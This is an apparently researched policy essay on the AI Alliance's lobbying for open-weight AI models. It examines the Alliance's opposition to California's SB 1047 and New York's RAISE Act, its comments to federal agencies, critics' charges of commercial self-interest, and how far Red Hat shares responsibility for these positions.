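The AI Alliance lobbies for open models as part of its work, and since 2025 it has had a trade association for this purpose. The Alliance opposed major bills on powerful AI in California and New York, and it exaggerated what the New York bill would do. But academics, civil society groups and even developers of closed models have made some of the same arguments. Red Hat has endorsed the general case for open models, but apparently not the campaign against either bill.

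### The charge

Critics argue that the Alliance's members earn more when capable models are free, that the Alliance asks governments for rules that keep them free, and that its talk of openness and safety makes those requests look public-spirited. Different critics make different parts of this argument.

In the Associated Press's launch-day report, *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*, O'Brien (2023) observed that technology leaders who called for regulation were also lobbying to make the rules suit them, and that the dispute over openness was partly about who would profit. When one product gets cheaper, people buy more of the products they use with it. AMD and Intel sell chips for running models, and IBM and Red Hat sell software. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving a model away and may weaken rivals that charge for theirs.

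Lazzaro's (2023) Fortune report, *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*, focused more on the word "open". It quoted researchers who had called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". Lazzaro suspected that Meta was trying to change the standard instead of meeting it, and asked whether this would benefit companies that were already powerful. Sriram Raghavan of IBM replied that the Alliance had no view yet on what "open" meant and would set up a working group to decide. Fifteen months later, the Alliance still thought a formal definition premature. Meanwhile, it counted a model as open if the weights were public under a permissive licence. This criterion suits members that keep their training data private.

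Other critics objected to releasing the models at all. David Evan Harris, a scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, told O'Brien that people could use them to spread disinformation during elections. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, said it was "completely irresponsible" to release them while there were no guardrails. Neither accused the Alliance of bad faith in the remarks O'Brien quoted, but if they are right, the rules the Alliance resists would protect the public from its members' products.

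Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary by Wang Zhiyuan, attacks the safety argument for open models. Wang was writing about an open letter that IBM, Meta and others signed in July 2026, not about the Alliance, but the Alliance reasons in much the same way. The signatories compare open models to open-source software, which is often safer because anyone can inspect it. Wang objects that nobody can read weights like source code, so the signatories are left with the weaker claim that a model is safe because outsiders can test it.

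Members of the Alliance made a similar charge against their rivals. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would favour their own models. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, told O'Brien that raising fears about open source was a "classic regulatory capture approach", meaning an attempt by companies to bend regulation in their favour.

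A commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted in 2023 that there were "commercial incentives against open source". He also feared that a future AI system might be able to start its own biological laboratory. The commercial incentive is no reason to dismiss that fear, and the Alliance's arguments shouldn't be dismissed for a commercial motive either.

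### Two early successes

In a 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to study powerful models with public weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, asked for comments and received 362, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The Alliance asked the agency to base any regulation on independent research into "marginal risk", the danger that an open model adds to what already exists. A model that guides a beginner through steps that no book explains adds far more danger than one that repeats a poison recipe from a library book.

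In July 2024 the agency concluded that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time", but should collect evidence and be ready to act. The AI Alliance welcomed the report and gave examples of useful open models, including IBM's Granite and Meta's Llama. The agency's conclusion was close to what the Alliance had wanted, but Google and Microsoft had also praised open models in their comments, so the Alliance can't take much of the credit.

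California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and would have let the state sue them if they didn't. The Alliance came out against it in May 2024. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes the Alliance calling the bill's requirements "technically infeasible". One requirement in early versions was a real problem for open models, because developers had to be able to shut a model down, and they can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, later limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control.

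The AI Alliance still supported a veto, arguing that the bill would make start-ups more dependent on proprietary systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

The Alliance's opposition can't be explained by its members' interest in open models alone, because OpenAI opposed the bill too. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate AI and suggested that companies would leave California. Some AI researchers at the University of California also signed a statement against the bill, according to CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) shared the worry about open source but supported the bill's aims and asked Wiener to improve it. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, is a founding member of the Alliance.

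### Requests to Washington and California in 2025

When the Trump administration asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan, the AI Alliance (2025) sent a comment on 14 March. The Alliance asked the government to favour open models in its purchasing, to make the National AI Research Resource permanent, and to keep export controls off open models.

The purchasing request went beyond protecting open models from restrictions. The Alliance asked that agencies not prefer proprietary models, which would put both kinds on equal terms. But it also asked them to "prioritize open models" whenever feasible, which would direct public money towards companies such as IBM and Red Hat.

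The request about the research resource was also awkward because the National Science Foundation, a founding member of the Alliance that led the programme's pilot, was one of the two bodies collecting the comments. There is a good public case for the programme, since few academics can afford enough computing power. But the Alliance's public members have interests of their own, so they aren't simply a check on the companies.

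The comment also supports the claim that safety work helps the Alliance lobby. The Alliance introduced itself by saying that it had "played a pivotal role" in projects including its taxonomy of evaluations and its risk assessments for particular industries. Neither was finished, so the Alliance oversold them, but this doesn't mean that it started them to impress officials.

The White House plan, published in July 2025, included recommendations to "encourage open source and open-weight AI" and to build up the research resource, as Dempsey and Santhanam note in *Why open source is integral to US AI research infrastructure* (2025). The administration had received more than 10,000 comments, many of them praising open source, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025). IBM had listed faster adoption of American open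 source AI as the first of four priorities in its *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025).

The Alliance had less success in California, where a group of experts was drafting a report on how to regulate powerful models after the veto. The Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* asked the group to explain why the state needed new laws at all, and objected to making developers "micromanage" what others did with their models. The Alliance pointed out that summarising a restaurant menu is harmless, while a bad summary of a patient's symptoms could be dangerous, although the technical task is the same. The hospital is in a better position than the model's developer to manage that risk. The argument doesn't work for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to make a weapon won't police their own use of a model. California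 passed a transparency law for developers of the most powerful models in September 2025.

### The letter against New York's RAISE Act

The Alliance's trade association, the AI Alliance Association, attacked New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in more detail in a letter to the state's legislative leaders on 10 June (AI Alliance Association, 2025). The legislature passed the bill on 12 June, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. The Alliance announced on 20 June that it had incorporated the Association.

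Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, bring the law closer to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table uses the bill's text and Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* to compare the bill with the final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

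| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for training | Those that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model; most duties apply only if yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million |
| Harm it aims to prevent | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
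| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the release would create an unreasonable risk of such harm | No such ban; large developers must publish their safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments |
| Harm done by someone else | Counts against the developer only under three conditions | A large developer may argue that someone else is responsible; the Act gives private parties no right to sue |

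The Association said that the bill would make open-source developers "liable for scenarios they cannot prevent". The text that the New York State Legislature passed excluded most such cases. If another person did the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own actions were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Under an earlier version, it was enough for the developer to have made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The Association seems to have known about the new wording, because it complained that the bill relied on "untested concepts" such as whether developers could reasonably foresee and prevent harm.

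The Association had a point here, because courts have applied the idea of foreseeable harm for well over a century, but not to open models. Suppose someone downloads a model, trains away its safeguards and uses it to help make a biological weapon. The developer could have prevented this by keeping the weights private. If a court considered that a reasonable precaution, publishing the weights of a very capable model would be legally risky. The legislature could have clarified this, but the Association opposed the bill without proposing an amendment.

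The claim that the bill was a "de facto ban" on large open models is weaker. The bill treated open and closed models alike and forbade a model's release only if it would create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It would have kept large open models out of New York if they all posed such a risk, which the Alliance is unlikely to concede, or if developers were too unsure of the law to release them. The second possibility is more plausible, and Hochul also thought that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", but the Association gave no example of a developer that planned to withhold a model. The final law has no ban of this kind and lets developers publish weights if they meet the same disclosure duties as everyone else.

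The Association also called computing power a "bad proxy" for risk, because developers keep finding ways to build better models with less of it. This is true, but a developer knows roughly how much computing a model will need before training it, and can't know the model's dangerous abilities until later. And if small models are becoming dangerous, the bill covered too few models, which is a weak reason to exempt the largest ones. The final law keeps the computing threshold and adds a revenue test, which spares smaller companies most of the work, though revenue is an even worse measure of danger. The Association had worried about start-ups that build on large models, but the law counts only the computing that a company has used itself, so it doesn't cover a start-up merely for adapting someone else's model.

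It is strange for an alliance devoted to openness to dismiss mandatory safety disclosures as "busy work". The law requires large developers to publish summaries of the tests they ran before release and what they found, which outsiders can't learn from a model's weights.

The Association failed to stop the law, but the industry weakened it. Andrews, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, attributes the changes to pressure from technology companies and the sponsors' opposing wish for stronger rules. No public evidence shows how much the Association's letter mattered.

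### The Association's own account

The Association is open about its purpose. On its page, the AI Alliance says that regulation could "significantly block" open models and that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded", without naming the other side. Members' dues pay for policy and advocacy, and the Association notifies members that they can't deduct the share spent on lobbying as a business expense. American trade associations routinely give such notices. This one shows that the Association expects to lobby but doesn't give an amount.

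The Association's plans for 2026 and 2027 include a publicity campaign, explanatory articles and briefings for Congress and the administration. It also wants to write an AI equivalent of the "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce", the Clinton administration's 1997 policy for business on the internet. That policy called for companies to take the lead and for government to avoid unnecessary restrictions, so the Association presumably wants similarly light rules for AI. The plans don't mention any particular bill.

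Lazzaro thought at the launch that members such as CERN, the National Science Foundation and more than a dozen academic institutions gave the Alliance "some sense of balance". These members have less influence on its lobbying, because a seat on the Association's policy steering committee comes with platinum membership, which a university or public agency is less likely to buy than a large company is.

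A better reply to the charge is that people without the companies' financial stake make similar arguments. In March 2024 a group of civil society organisations and academics sent the Commerce Department a letter on the benefits of open models, published as the R Street Institute's *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the NTIA that public weights may lead to more independent testing and more competition, but it also warned of disadvantages. The benefits of openness are real even though the Alliance has a financial interest in them.

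### How far Red Hat is responsible

The Alliance says in a footnote to its Action Plan comment that the content does not reflect the views of "any particular member organization". The letter on the RAISE Act bears only the Association's name. The statement on SB 1047 is less carefully worded. It ends with "We, members of the AI Alliance, share these concerns", which, taken literally, includes both Red Hat and NASA. NASA is unlikely to have taken sides on a Californian bill, so the phrase is poor evidence of what any one member thought.

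Red Hat seems to have made no public statement of its own on SB 1047 or the RAISE Act. It has no known office in the Alliance, so it may have had little say in the wording. But it lets the Association display its name, and it could have distanced itself from these positions if it disagreed.

Red Hat's publications are in line with the Alliance's general view. Heidi Dempsey, Red Hat's US research director, wrote the article on research infrastructure for the company's magazine with Peter Santhanam, a retired IBM researcher representing the Alliance. They reject the idea that open models are dangerous and closed ones safe. They argue that both kinds produce false statements, but that outsiders can test an open model, retrain it to behave more safely and share the results. They don't discuss people who retrain a model to behave less safely.

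Red Hat took a clearer position in the summer of 2026, when it signed the open letter that Wang criticised, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter appeared on 24 July, days after reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The signatories ask policymakers to fund shared data and testing tools, widen access to computing power, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of the weights and can't easily trace modified copies. The Association had not acknowledged such risks to New York's legislators.

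IBM and Meta were among the first 25 signatories, and Red Hat joined later. By 3 August there were more than 270, but neither the Alliance nor the Association was among them. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted at first that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies with most to gain from a crackdown on open models, had not signed, but OpenAI and Google then did. Red Hat is therefore one of a broad group of signatories, and its signature commits it to the Alliance's general aim but not to the Alliance's case against either state bill.
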